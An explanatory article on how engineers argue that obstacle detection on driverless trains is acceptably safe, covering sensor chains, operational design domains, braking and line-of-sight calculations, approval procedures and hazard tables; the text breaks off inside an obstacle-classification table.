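# Proving the safety of obstacle detection on autonomous rail vehicles

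## What does obstacle detection do on a driverless train, and what is a proof of safety?

Obstacle detection means finding people, vehicles and objects on or near the track and making the train sound a warning, slow down or stop. On most railways, a driver still does this by looking out of the cab window. On a driverless train, an obstacle detector, made up of onboard sensors and software, finds obstacles and reports them to the train's control system. A proof of safety is an argument, backed by evidence, that the railway may rely on this detector for a particular use. Engineers have long written such proofs for brakes and signals, but they have much less experience writing them for software trained on photographs to recognise people.

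A driver who sees something ahead must first judge what response it needs. A plastic bag needs none, a track worker may need only a warning, and a car stuck on a level crossing needs the strongest response available. The train cannot steer around an obstacle, so the driver has few options. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) lists only two, the horn and the emergency brake.

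A train has to start braking early because a steel wheel on a steel rail has far less grip than a rubber tyre on asphalt, and grip limits how hard the train can brake before its wheels lock and slide. The train's mass makes braking harder still, since the brakes must turn all its energy of motion into heat. On a long freight train, the brake command also takes some seconds to travel along the air pipe to the last wagon. Tagiew estimates that a rail vehicle needs roughly five times the braking distance of a road vehicle. Using a simple assumption about the brakes, he calculates 652 metres for a train at 130 km/h.

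So the driver often cannot prevent a collision and can only make it less severe. Tagiew considers that same train approaching a car stranded on the track. If the horn and brake both start 350 metres away, about the farthest point at which he expects someone in the car to hear the horn, his formula gives that person about eleven and a half seconds to get out, compared with just under ten without the brake. Even with braking, the train reaches the car at nearly 90 km/h, fast enough to kill anyone still inside. Most of the benefit here comes from the horn, so equipment that can only brake would do only part of the driver's job.

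Drivers also hear and feel an impact. Tagiew calls this function collision detection and treats it as separate from obstacle detection, which happens before contact. Tagiew expects railways to keep needing collision detection because collision prediction will never be free of errors. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out initial requirements for equipment that registers when a train has struck or run over something.

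### Why signalling does not do this job

Railways already have equipment that stops trains automatically, but it does not stop them for a fallen tree. Signalling keeps trains apart by reserving a stretch of track for one train at a time. Train protection, the part of the system that acts on the brakes, enforces the speed limit and stops a train at the end of the stretch it may use. Both rely on information about trains, switches and signals, so they do not detect a tree on the track.

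One example is the line between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, where an empty passenger train drove itself between stations and yards in a trial in the summer of 2025 (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026, *Results of automatically stabling a train*). The line has three level crossings with automatic barriers and no signals to protect them. A car stalled on one of these crossings would not change any signal, so train protection would let a train hit it at full line speed.

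The railway scale of automation, which runs from grade of automation 0 (GoA0) to GoA4, shows how tasks are divided between staff and automated systems. The table condenses the version in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

| Grade | Name | Who keeps trains on a safe route and apart? | Who prevents collisions with obstacles and people? | Who puts the train into service and supervises its condition? |
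|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA1 | Non-automated | Technical system | Staff | Staff |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Technical system | Staff | Staff |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Technical system | Technical system | Staff |
| GoA4 | Unattended | Technical system | Technical system | Technical system |

From GoA1 upwards, equipment keeps trains a safe distance apart. At GoA2, the automation also drives from one stop to the next, but a driver still watches the line. At GoA3, the equipment takes over that task. Staff may be aboard a GoA3 train, but nobody drives it, and a GoA4 train can run with no staff aboard.

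Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, and Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that they do so without any machine learning. They run in a controlled environment, which required new infrastructure and new trains. Tunnels, fences and platform barriers keep people and objects off the track, so there is little left to detect. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) likewise notes that an obstacle is rather unlikely in an underground system, but not in front of a tram, a regional train or a high-speed train. Tagiew judges that fencing a whole main-line network would cost more than it is worth. The metros' good record therefore proves little about an open line, and Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, reject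 metros as a standard of comparison except for selected safety objectives.

### From sensor to brake

Braakman and colleagues document the complete chain on their Dutch train, which covered about 392 kilometres in 49 autonomous runs with a safety driver aboard.

Obstacle detection starts with sensors. A camera gives a detailed picture, but it needs light, and a single camera can't measure distance. A lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, though its points become sparser with range. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which work better in fog but give a coarser outline. The Dutch train carried no radar, but it had a lidar, a thermal camera, a zoom camera and a stereo camera, whose two lenses capture slightly different views from which software can calculate distance. Only the stereo camera was active during the moving tests, because the team had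 had reliability problems with the lidar unit and wanted a simple system.

The pictures go to a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The team trained it on 8,835 images to mark persons, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops (the barriers at the end of a track), which it chose because they appeared in its recordings. The network had no category for large animals, trees, rocks, floods or fires, which are also on Tagiew's list of what can turn up on a main line.

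A tracking filter then links the marks from one picture to the next. It removes marks that appear only once and keeps track of an object when the network briefly fails to detect it. The software works out the object's position from the stereo picture, with a distance error below 10 per cent over the first 100 metres.

The software then has to decide whether the object is in the way of this train. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) gives the need to associate obstacles with the train's own track as one reason why detection criteria from cars do not carry over. A train passing very close on the neighbouring track may be entirely normal. On the Dutch train, a second learned model estimated from the image where the rails ran, up to the first switch, and the software measured how far each object was to the side of the track. The train stopped for an object on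 the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed down for one up to one and a half metres away. Tagiew observes that far ahead in a curve, a small error in distance determines whether an object is judged to be inside the clearance profile, the space that must be free for the train to pass.

The remaining stages use no machine learning. Control software picks the nearest relevant object and converts it into either an end of the permitted route, as for a red signal, or a temporary speed limit. The automatic driving equipment can already process both, and it calculates a braking curve without needing information about the reason. As a precaution, the software treats every object as somewhat closer than measured and keeps a stop in force for a while after the object has gone from view. If an obstacle appears within 15 metres, or if the perception equipment reports that it cannot function,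 the software requests full service braking directly. Each of the four computing stages takes at most 100 to 128 milliseconds. The team allowed one second from picture to braking, which also covers the camera, the data network and the brakes' response.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a shunting system, developed by Thales, with the same split between AI-based perception and deterministic control of the locomotive. The split is useful because engineers can check fixed braking logic by established methods, which confines the difficult part of the proof to perception.

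Two documents cover what happens after a stop, and they differ. On the Dutch train, the restriction lapsed once the obstacle had gone. For an unattended passenger train, the Office of Rail and Road expects an authorised person to record the suspected cause, confirm that someone has resolved it and establish that it is safe to continue.

Any link in the chain can fail, and the result is either a missed detection or a false alarm. A missed detection is an approach to an obstacle in which the detector fails to report it, or reports it too late for the train to respond as needed. A false alarm is a report of an obstacle that is absent or needs no response. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles in their moving tests, which took place at 20 km/h in good weather, although the safety driver had to step in on some approaches in the early phase. On 600 stored pictures, the network missed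 some objects, mostly those that were distant or in crowds. The false alarms on the railway line came from people standing near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and from trains on adjacent tracks in curves.

Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by making the detector more or less sensitive, but this increases the other kind. The most sensitive setting is a problem because even a low rate of false alarms can stop a train repeatedly. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, nearly all of them of an empty track. If one in every 10,000 pictures caused a false alarm that the tracking filter let through, the train would brake needlessly three or four times an hour. Many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped completely, as Tagiew notes, and each such stop holds up traffic and can damage the vehicle. Thomas and Conrad therefore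 list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals, along with recognizing dangerous objects and people.

### What a proof of safety can claim

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs how railways in the European Union assess changes, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". This definition allows some risk to remain, whereas "safe" in everyday speech suggests that no harm can happen. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a train running towards a person the detector has not reported.

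A proof of safety is an argument that, for a stated use, the remaining risk is acceptable. It cannot guarantee that hazards will never arise. If someone steps out from behind a bridge pier thirty metres ahead of a fast train, neither a perfect sensor nor an alert driver will prevent the collision. According to Delseny and colleagues, European rules allow three ways to show that the risk is acceptable: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in service, or an explicit analysis of the risk. The first is of little help at present because, according to Thomas and Conrad, no general set of rules yet exists for safety-critical systems that use machine learning.

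A proof of safety applies only to the stated use. Part of that statement is the operational design domain (ODD), the list of conditions for which engineers designed the system, covering terrain, speed, weather and light. In the Dutch trial, the team tested detection of a person on the track with a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, in daylight. This suited a shunting yard, where a person on the track will normally be a railway worker in such a vest. The test provides very little evidence that the system would detect a child in a dark coat on an open line at dusk. Braakman and colleagues likewise decline to conclude from their results that a complete GoA4 system is ready for service.

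A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. A reader should be able to trace its top claim to the particular test, calculation or design feature that supports it. Many of the supporting claims concern single functions, which railway engineers grade by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A higher level sets a lower numerical band for the rate of dangerous failures and requires more rigorous development. The level applies to a function, such as "stop the train for an obstacle on its track", rather than to the whole train. Obstacle detection can also fail when its equipment is working properly. The Dutch train braked when its perception equipment reported a fault, but there would be no fault to report if a working camera and network overlooked a person.

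### Who does what in a European approval

The European Commission places the main duty on the proposer, the party that wants to make the change. This can be the manufacturer, the train operator, the infrastructure manager (the owner or keeper of the track) or a company in charge of maintenance. The proposer first decides whether the change is significant, using criteria including how bad a failure could be, how novel the technology is, how complex the change is and whether anyone can monitor and reverse it afterwards. Using a learned detector instead of a driver to watch for obstacles would almost certainly be significant. The proposer must then identify the hazards, assess the risks and show that the safety measures are sufficient. It is also responsible for risks that its suppliers introduce.

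A manufacturer can seldom do this alone. It has the data on its sensors and software, but according to Tagiew, an explicit risk analysis also needs the timetable, the route geometry, the likelihood of obstacles, the load and the number of passengers. The operator and the infrastructure manager hold most of that information.

An independent assessor, which the regulation calls the assessment body, then examines how the proposer ran the risk process and what the results were, and writes a safety assessment report. The proposer appoints the assessor unless the law has already designated one, and may even choose a department of its own company. As a safeguard, a national body must have accredited or recognised the assessor as competent and independent, unless the national safety authority does the assessment itself. The proposer, not the assessor, formally accepts the change as safe, based on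 the report.

The authority decides whether the vehicle may enter service. According to Delseny and colleagues, it relies heavily on the independent expert's opinion. If that opinion does not give enough confidence, the applicant may have to supply further evidence. A design that departs from the EU's technical specifications for trains goes through a longer process. The manufacturer lists where the design departs from them and submits the list to the Commission, which may consult the EU Agency for Railways. If the Commission agrees, experts write new specifications and a new method of evaluation for the design; otherwise, the manufacturer cannot use it.

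## How do the intended use and the terrain decide what the detector must be able to do?

A requirement such as "detect a person on the track" is too vague to build or test until it includes a distance, and the distance depends on the railway. A locomotive at walking pace in a flat yard can stop within a few metres, but it may need half a kilometre when hauling a train downhill at 80 km/h. The proposer therefore starts the proof by defining the intended use: what the vehicle is for, where and how it runs, and who or what supports it.

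### What the definition has to contain

The definition starts with the route, which a railway can survey in advance. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, 2025) points out that the layout of a line stays fixed, while the weather, the light and the occasional obstacle change. It also notes that different stretches call for different driving, since a train has to stop when approaching a station but keep its speed when approaching a green signal. The definition therefore needs the permitted speed, curves, gradients, bridges, tunnels and level crossings for each stretch, rather than just one top speed for the whole line.

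The description of the intended use must also cover the train in the worst condition in which it may still run, with the heaviest permitted load and the weakest permitted brakes, for instance after staff have switched off a faulty brake on one vehicle. It must also define weather and light conditions in numbers, such as a minimum visibility in metres, because engineers cannot test a detector against "good weather".

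Fences and level crossings affect how often the train will meet people and who they are. In a fenced yard they will mostly be trained staff, but near a gap in the fence beside a school they may be children.

The definition must also specify who helps when the train cannot handle a situation automatically. An attendant on a GoA3 train can get out and look at what is on the track. On a GoA4 train with nobody aboard, someone has to travel to the site or look through the train's cameras from a control centre. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn are preparing to control an ICE 4, a German high-speed train, remotely within a depot over a public 5G network, including under varying connection conditions. If a safety argument relies on a remote operator, the definition must state where the connection is good enough, how much delay is acceptable and how many trains one person may supervise.

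The operating conditions in this definition make up the ODD. *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, divides them into scenery (the fixed surroundings), environmental conditions (the weather and light) and dynamic elements (whatever moves).

Engineers then have to turn the definition into requirements. German rules tell drivers to watch the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wire for irregularities that could endanger the train. Drivers understand "irregularity" without a definition, but engineers must specify in numbers what a detector has to detect. The research project safe.trAIn, in which a German consortium studied AI for a driverless regional train from 2022 to 2025, tried to do this. According to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the project's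 engineers asked at what distance the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. They left it to the train operator to list which objects require a response.

The project also divided the space ahead of the train into three zones. The system only observes objects in the outermost zone, prepares to respond to objects in the middle zone, and responds immediately to objects in the zone nearest to the clearance profile or overlapping the profile. The right width for these zones depends on the location. People on a platform routinely stand at a distance from the train that would be alarming on an open line, and such people caused some of the false alarms in the Dutch trial.

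### What the terrain does to sight, braking and escape

Rails make part of the task easier than on a road because the train's future path is known. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) describes a locomotive's entire route as distances along one curved line. A road-rail vehicle, which can run on rails and also drive on ordinary ground, has this advantage only while it is on the track. Off the track, it can drive around an obstacle, but the space it must check changes each time it steers.

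Light and laser pulses travel in straight lines. On a curve, a building, hillside, parked train or anything else close to the inside of the track can therefore hide what lies ahead.

A **cutting**, where the railway runs below the surrounding ground, brings an earth wall close to the track. The wall shortens the view on curves and makes it hard for a person to climb out of the way. An **embankment** usually gives a better view, but a person on it may have only a narrow strip to stand on before the ground falls away, and a train that derails after hitting something may go down the slope.

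Tunnel mouths are difficult for cameras. A camera adjusted to sunlight shows the inside of the tunnel as black, and on the way out the daylight can wash out the picture. Lidar supplies its own light, so the change affects it less. Inside the tunnel, the train also loses satellite positioning and needs another way to locate itself on its map. A person in the tunnel can escape only where there is a walkway or a recess in the wall.

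**Bridges** over the line have piers that can hide a person until the last moment, and objects can fall from them directly in front of a train. On a bridge that carries the line, the main problem is getting off in time. A person 50 metres from the end of a narrow bridge, running at 4 metres per second, needs 12.5 seconds to get off. A train at 80 km/h covers about 280 metres in that time, so the warning must start at roughly that distance, regardless of how quickly the train can brake.

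Vegetation changes with the seasons. A branch that grows into the clearance profile can cause false alarms, and a bush on the inside of a curve can block a view that was clear when surveyors measured the line in winter. In autumn, crushed leaves make the rails slippery.

**Gradients** mainly affect braking, because gravity works against the brakes on a descent. The top of a hill also limits how far the sensor can see. If the sensor is 3 metres above the rail and the crest has a radius of 2,000 metres, the top of an object half a metre high comes into view at about 150 metres.

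**Street running**, where trams share the road with cars and pedestrians, changes the task most. Cars and people are constantly in the tram's path but usually leave it before the tram arrives. If the detector ordered a stop for every object in the clearance profile, the tram would hardly move, so the system also has to predict what cars and people will do next. Trams can stop in a shorter distance than main-line trains, though, because they run more slowly and many have magnetic brakes that press directly on the rail.

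### How fast can a train go round a curve it cannot see past?

An illustrative calculation shows how speed, gradient and curvature combine. The numbers are plausible but do not describe any particular train. The stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2(a − g·i)),

where v is the speed in metres per second and t is the delay between the moment the obstacle becomes visible and the moment the brakes take effect. The deceleration from the brakes is a, the acceleration due to gravity is g (9.81 m/s²), and i is the downhill gradient, so a 2% descent has i = 0.02. The first term is the distance the train covers before it begins to slow down. The second is the distance it covers while braking, and it grows with the square of the speed.

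At 80 km/h, with a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs about 375 metres to stop on level track. On a 2% descent, gravity cancels more than a quarter of the braking effort, and the distance rises to about 512 metres.

On a curve, how far the detector can see depends on the curve's radius, R, and the distance, m, from the track to the nearest thing that blocks the view on the inside. The longest clear line of sight starts at the train, just touches the obstruction and meets the track again further on. By Pythagoras, the square of half its length is R² − (R − m)². When m is much smaller than R, the whole line is about √(8Rm) long. With a radius of 500 metres and a side clearance of 5 metres, the line of sight is about 141 metres.

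The train therefore detects an obstacle at 141 metres but needs 375 metres to stop. For several curves, the table gives the highest speed at which the train could stop within its line of sight, with 5 metres of side clearance and the same brakes and delay in each case.

| Curve radius | Line of sight | Highest speed on the level | Highest speed on a 2% descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 110 m | 42 km/h | 36 km/h |
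| 500 m | 141 m | 48 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 200 m | 58 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 2,000 m | 283 m | 69 km/h | 59 km/h |

To stop in time from 80 km/h, the train would need a curve radius of about 3,500 metres on level track, or about 6,600 metres on the descent.

A better detector would hardly raise the permissible speed in the 500-metre curve. Even if the sensors recognised every obstacle the instant it came into view and the brakes took effect without delay, the speed would rise only from 48 to 51 km/h on level track. A sensor with a range of one kilometre would not help either, because the hillside blocks its view after 141 metres.

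If the train nevertheless enters the curve at 80 km/h, it reaches a stationary obstacle at about 65 km/h, roughly seven seconds after first detecting it. That may be enough time for a person who hears the horn to step aside, but it is of little help to someone trapped in a car.

The railway can deal with the gap by lowering the speed, but every journey then takes longer. It can also add another safeguard, such as a fence or a trackside sensor that monitors the hidden stretch and reports to the signalling. Cutting back the hillside would work in principle, but at 80 km/h on level track it would mean clearing more than 35 metres on the inside of the curve. Alternatively, the proposer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps because people seldom enter this stretch. That argument often starts from the fact that a human driver cannot see past the hillside either.

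The result also depends on conditions that no camera measures directly. If wet leaves reduce the achievable deceleration to 0.4 m/s², the stopping distance from 80 km/h grows to about 640 metres on the level and over 1,200 metres on the descent. If bushes reduce the side clearance from 5 metres to 2, the line of sight shrinks to 89 metres and the permissible speed on the level drops to 38 km/h. A safety case that assumes 5 metres of clearance therefore depends on someone cutting the bushes, and the intended use should include that duty.

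### What happens when conditions leave the ODD?

A train may start in clear weather and run into fog. Meller and colleagues list three responses to restricted conditions such as extreme weather or poor visibility: the train slows down, a human provides additional supervision, or driverless operation ends. The definition of intended use has to specify which response applies in each case and who triggers it.

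The train must also slow down in time. Suppose fog reduces visibility to 100 metres while the illustrative train is running at 80 km/h on level track. It can stop within that distance only from about 40 km/h or less, and slowing to that speed takes nearly 290 metres. Until then, it is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The railway can avoid this if the train slows down while visibility is still well above the limit, or if the control centre warns it before it reaches the fog. Fixed terrain is easier to handle because the train can use a map to slow down before every tunnel.

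Stopping is not always safe. A train that stops in a tunnel may be hard to evacuate, and one that stops on a level crossing blocks the crossing. The definition should therefore also specify where the train may stop.

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a paper on road vehicles, similarly argues that restricting the ODD narrows the scope of a safety case, but that developers must also ensure the vehicle will not leave its ODD to complete the case. For example, a restriction such as "not approved for fog" is of little use if the train cannot recognise fog.

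### How safe.trAIn built its ODD

Anything missing from the ODD is also missing from what developers base on it, including the training images, the tests and the safety case. In *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) consider an inadequate ODD a major safety concern for the entire development. They propose a method, developed in the safe.trAIn project, for building and maintaining an ODD.

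The method uses a general taxonomy and a separate description for each particular use. The taxonomy lists conditions that can affect a train, arranged in categories and subcategories, with a way of measuring each condition. The description sets limits on those conditions for one use. In an invented example, the taxonomy includes "visibility, in metres", and the description for one branch line requires at least 500 metres.

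*Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr*, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, is the final report of a project led by the research organisation Fraunhofer. The team first gathered material from ODDs for cars, existing structured descriptions of railways and the system's requirements. They then drafted a prototype for one example and took it to workshops, where groups of experts said what they needed from it. Representatives of these groups reviewed each revision. The project as a whole began with a person on the track in ideal conditions and dealt with large obstacles only in its second half.

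An ODD of this kind soon becomes too large to check by reading, so Fraunhofer wrote software for it. Developers enter the ODD as structured text, and the program tracks versions. It can also link the ODD's terms to the labels people have attached to training pictures, and show where the two do and do not overlap. For example, if an ODD included snow but no picture was labelled "snow", the developers would know that they could not yet show that the training data covered snow.

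Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* recommends keeping separate views of the possible conditions, those the operator expects and those the system currently supports. The gap between expected and supported conditions is the most useful result for a proof, because it shows where developers must either improve the system or restrict its use. For example, an analysis by Weiß and Drabek's team suggested that one model had weaknesses in inner-city areas, and the team noted that the ODD could exclude them. This would be a serious loss for a railway, since many regional trains end their journey in a city.

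Work on the ODD continues after development, because a new housing estate beside the line or a timetable change can make the old description wrong even if the train stays the same. DIN's specification, which grew out of the safe.trAIn taxonomy, assigns tasks to every phase from the first operational concept through risk analysis, design and validation to monitoring in service.

### Can anyone show that an ODD is complete?

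Nobody can list everything that might appear on a railway line, so Weiß and Zeller's team claim only "sufficient completeness". *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument for this claim, which rests on the process and combines several kinds of evidence because no single test or calculation could establish completeness.

This is a reasonable way to argue, and engineers also use it for lists of hazards. But a careful process can show only that competent people searched, not that they found everything. For example, safe.trAIn used a Fraunhofer program that marks objects missing from the ODD's list of expected classes. In pictures from a test site, the program marked a small signal between two tracks. A signal is ordinary railway equipment, but the list did not include it.

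Combinations of conditions are the harder problem. Ten conditions with five possible values each already give almost ten million combinations, and a real ODD has far more than ten conditions. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites this "state explosion" as one criticism of the ODD approach in rail. It recommends an operational domain model instead, which describes the railway independently of any particular automated system. Hunter, who also favours such a model, adds that hazards and safe limits change as a train passes from one state to another. This fits the curve calculation, where a speed that is safe on one stretch is far too high on the next. An operational domain model could also be useful to several manufacturers, but it would not reduce the number of combinations that a given detector has to handle.

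Developers can also assign probabilities to the combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) simplifies a layered road traffic model for rail around the clearance profile. Parts of the model can depend on each other, so the presence of people or vehicles can vary with the weather, for example. Such a model lets developers concentrate on likely combinations, but they would still have to look separately for rare ones with severe consequences.

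safe.trAIn did not solve this problem. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show that its detector was reliable in corner cases, meaning unusual situations at the edge of the ODD or unusual combinations within it. For that, developers would first need a method of finding the corner cases. Meller and colleagues say that the project never aimed at a full proof of safety, only at making the general procedure clear. Testing organisations reviewed the concept, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, but a review of a concept is not an approval of a train.

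### Dividing the ODD into small domains

Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal, published by Schleiss and colleagues in 2022, to make a large ODD manageable by dividing it into very narrow micro-ODDs. One might cover an adult standing on straight track in dry daylight, and another the same adult at dusk. Developers write requirements for each micro-ODD, then check that the training data represent it properly and that the detector performs well in it. Checking each one separately reveals failures in particular conditions that would otherwise be hidden by a good average.

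Schäfer and Cichon tried a version of this idea on a simulated shunting locomotive in the Munich North marshalling yard. They limited the task to one movement, from a dead-end track through three switches to track 112, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four scenarios, with a new one starting wherever something about the track changed, for instance at a signal or a switch.

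The researchers replaced real obstacles with cubes because a list of specific objects, such as deer, shopping trolleys and fallen branches, will always leave something out. A cube stands for any object of roughly its size, and the detector only has to detect that something is there, not identify it. The cubes' edges ranged from half a metre, which the researchers took as the size of the smallest object a detector must detect, to 3 metres, roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon.

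The detector was an open-source program that groups lidar points into clusters and checks whether any cluster reaches into the clearance profile. In 56 simulated runs, the researchers found several serious defects:

- The program detected the smaller cubes but became unreliable at about 2 metres and missed the largest ones, because its default settings did not group their points into a single object.
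- It stopped for objects on a neighbouring track that were outside the clearance profile.
- With no obstacle in the way, the locomotive drove past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

A test plan would have missed the first defect if its designers had assumed, as most people would, that a detector that finds a half-metre cube will also find a wagon-sized one.

The unnecessary stops came from the map, which described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, or about one every 56 metres if they were evenly spaced. According to the curve formula, a straight line between two points 56 metres apart on a curve with a radius of 200 metres departs from the real track by up to 2 metres. This figure is illustrative, but an error of that size is enough for the system to place a wagon on the next track in the train's path, or a person on the train's own track outside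 it. The safe.trAIn engineers also found switches and crossings difficult when they built the digital map for their test site. A proof therefore has to cover the accuracy of the map as well as that of the sensors.

Small domains make it easier to argue that the whole track is covered, because every metre can belong to exactly one section and a reviewer can see whether any stretch is missing. Gaps in the range of weather, light and obstacles are harder to spot, because these have no such natural order. Using cubes to represent obstacles reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a person lying between the rails is lower than the smallest cube and a hanging cable reflects far fewer laser pulses. The Munich runs also took place in a simulation with a single kind of weather, and they are useful mainly for the defects they exposed.

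### How railways restrict the use today

Current projects make the detector's task easier by restricting where and how the train runs. Some are in regular service, while others are demonstrations or plans.

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron ore trains in the desert of Western Australia under the name AutoHaul. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025) label it as automatic train operation over ETCS, the European Train Control System, which provides train protection. Its regular service shows that a GoA4 train can run outside a tunnel. But few people live near the line and the trains carry no passengers, so there are fewer encounters and fewer people at risk. AutoHaul's record is therefore weak evidence of safety on a commuter line with footpaths and stations.

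Higgins (2026), in *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, reports that Switzerland's Federal Office of Transport approved GoA2 operation on the 13-kilometre line. The driver still supervises the journey and can intervene, so this approval does not depend on an obstacle detector. In February 2026, the operator, BLT, planned to introduce unattended GoA4 operation by the end of the year, but only inside its new depot. In a depot, trains can move slowly and the operator can control who enters, so a detector needs less range.

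The German project AutomatedTrain also concentrates on the start and end of a train's working day. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook* (2026), Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company and eight partners are testing driverless runs from and back to the sidings, along with automatic preparation and shutdown. They equipped two trains, a Siemens Mireo and a Class 430 from the Stuttgart suburban network. They held demonstration runs of the Class 430 for invited guests in Esslingen in June 2026, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain*.

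The presentation with the Mireo followed on 8 September 2026 at a site of the freight railway HVLE in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). In its own statement under the same title, Siemens Mobility claims technical feasibility for bringing trains into service and stabling them, which does not amount to an approval for passenger service. Press reports made the presentation sound broader. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a demonstration "on an open rail network". Mediafax reports that driverless trains will not enter commercial service immediately. The results are to feed into standards first and into authorisation procedures later.

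Moscow is testing a more ambitious use. *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (Sputnik, August 2026) reports GoA4 tests of a Lastochka, an electric passenger train, on open city lines. One operator in a control centre watches up to four trains and steps in if something goes wrong. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its short report gives no speeds, failure rates or approval conditions. A version with a driver aboard has carried passengers since August 2024, but that service is weak evidence of how the train would perform without one.

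Remote supervision helps far more once the train has stopped, when an operator can examine a picture and decide whether the train may continue. In the 500-metre curve, the obstacle comes into view only about seven seconds before a train at 80 km/h reaches it. In that time, the operator would have to notice which of four trains needs attention, understand the picture and act. An operator who took four seconds would leave the train about 50 metres of track, in which it could barely slow down. If the detector has missed the obstacle, the operator may not know to look.

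The largest commitment so far is an order, announced in February 2026 and worth around three billion euros, for 226 four-car trains for GoA4 operation on the Copenhagen suburban network (DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler, *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen*, 2026). The companies call the network the world's largest open railway system of this kind. The order shows that a railway is willing to plan for unattended trains outside closed metro tunnels, but running them requires separate approval.

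## Which hazards must the safety assessment cover?

Once the proposer has defined where and how the train will run, the safety team has to work out what could go wrong. It answers a fixed series of questions: what belongs to the system, what each function should do, how it can fail, in what situation the failure would matter, what harm could follow, and which safeguards already exist. Because the series is fixed, a reviewer can check that the team answered every question.

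One function of the detector might be "request a stop for a person on the track". Engineers look for ways it could fail by working through a list of keywords. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), a study of automatic train operation from the EU's rail research partnership, uses five keywords, which cover a function that acts when it should not, fails to act when it should, acts too early, acts too late or acts incorrectly. The analysts then trace each failure from the function to its module, then to the train and the railway.

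If the stop request is missing, the driving software keeps the train moving towards the person at the same speed. This hazard becomes an accident only in some situations, for instance if the person has their back to the train and is wearing headphones. The existing safeguards might be a fence or a rule that closes the track while people work on it.

The Europe's Rail analysis did not cover obstacle detection, but its keywords fit the subject well. The table applies them to six detector failures, using invented situations.

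| Failure | Keyword | Situation | Possible harm | Safeguard outside the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missed | Fails to act | Landslip across the line after heavy rain | Derailment | Slope sensors, if the line has them |
| Object seen too late | Acts late | Car stalled on a crossing beyond a curve | Deaths in the car | Barriers that keep most cars off the crossing |
| Object placed on the wrong track | Acts incorrectly | Worker on the train's own track, placed on the next one | Worker struck | Closing the track during work |
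| Object wrongly judged harmless | Acts incorrectly | Steel beam classified as packaging | Derailment | Staff who report lost loads |
| Movement wrongly predicted | Acts incorrectly | Cyclist who slows down at a crossing, then rides on | Cyclist struck | Barriers, lights and bells |
| False alarm | Acts when it should not | Emergency stop in a tunnel for a plastic bag | Falls on board, stranded passengers | Control centre that can release the train |

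Whether a detector's report comes too late depends on the response it has to trigger. The example train from the curve calculation needs about 375 metres to stop from 80 km/h on level track. If the detector reports a stranded car at 200 metres, the train still hits it at about 56 km/h. If a report at that distance also triggers the horn, a person walking on the track has about ten seconds to step aside. A safety team therefore has to assess lateness separately for each required response.

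A position error, for instance from an inaccurate map, can cause the system to miss a person or stop the train needlessly. Signalling normally detects a wagon actually on the train's own track, but there is no such backup for a person.

### Which obstacle needs which response?

A detector can trigger the right response only if engineers have decided what each kind of obstacle requires. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, sort obstacles by whether they can move, whether they are in or beside the clearance profile, and whether they endanger the train or only whoever the train hits. They based the required responses on a survey of Serbian train drivers.

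| Class | Examples | Required response | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Fixed, in the profile, harmless | Packaging, thin branches | None | None |
| 1.2 Fixed, in the profile, a nuisance | Thick branches, leaves, deeper water | Slow down, stop if necessary but without emergency braking, tell the control centre | Damage, disruption |
| 1.3 Fixed, in the profile, dangerous to the train | Rail vehicles, large heaps of earth or stones | Stop before the obstacle, with the emergency brake if the distance requires it, and tell the control centre | Catastrophic for the train |
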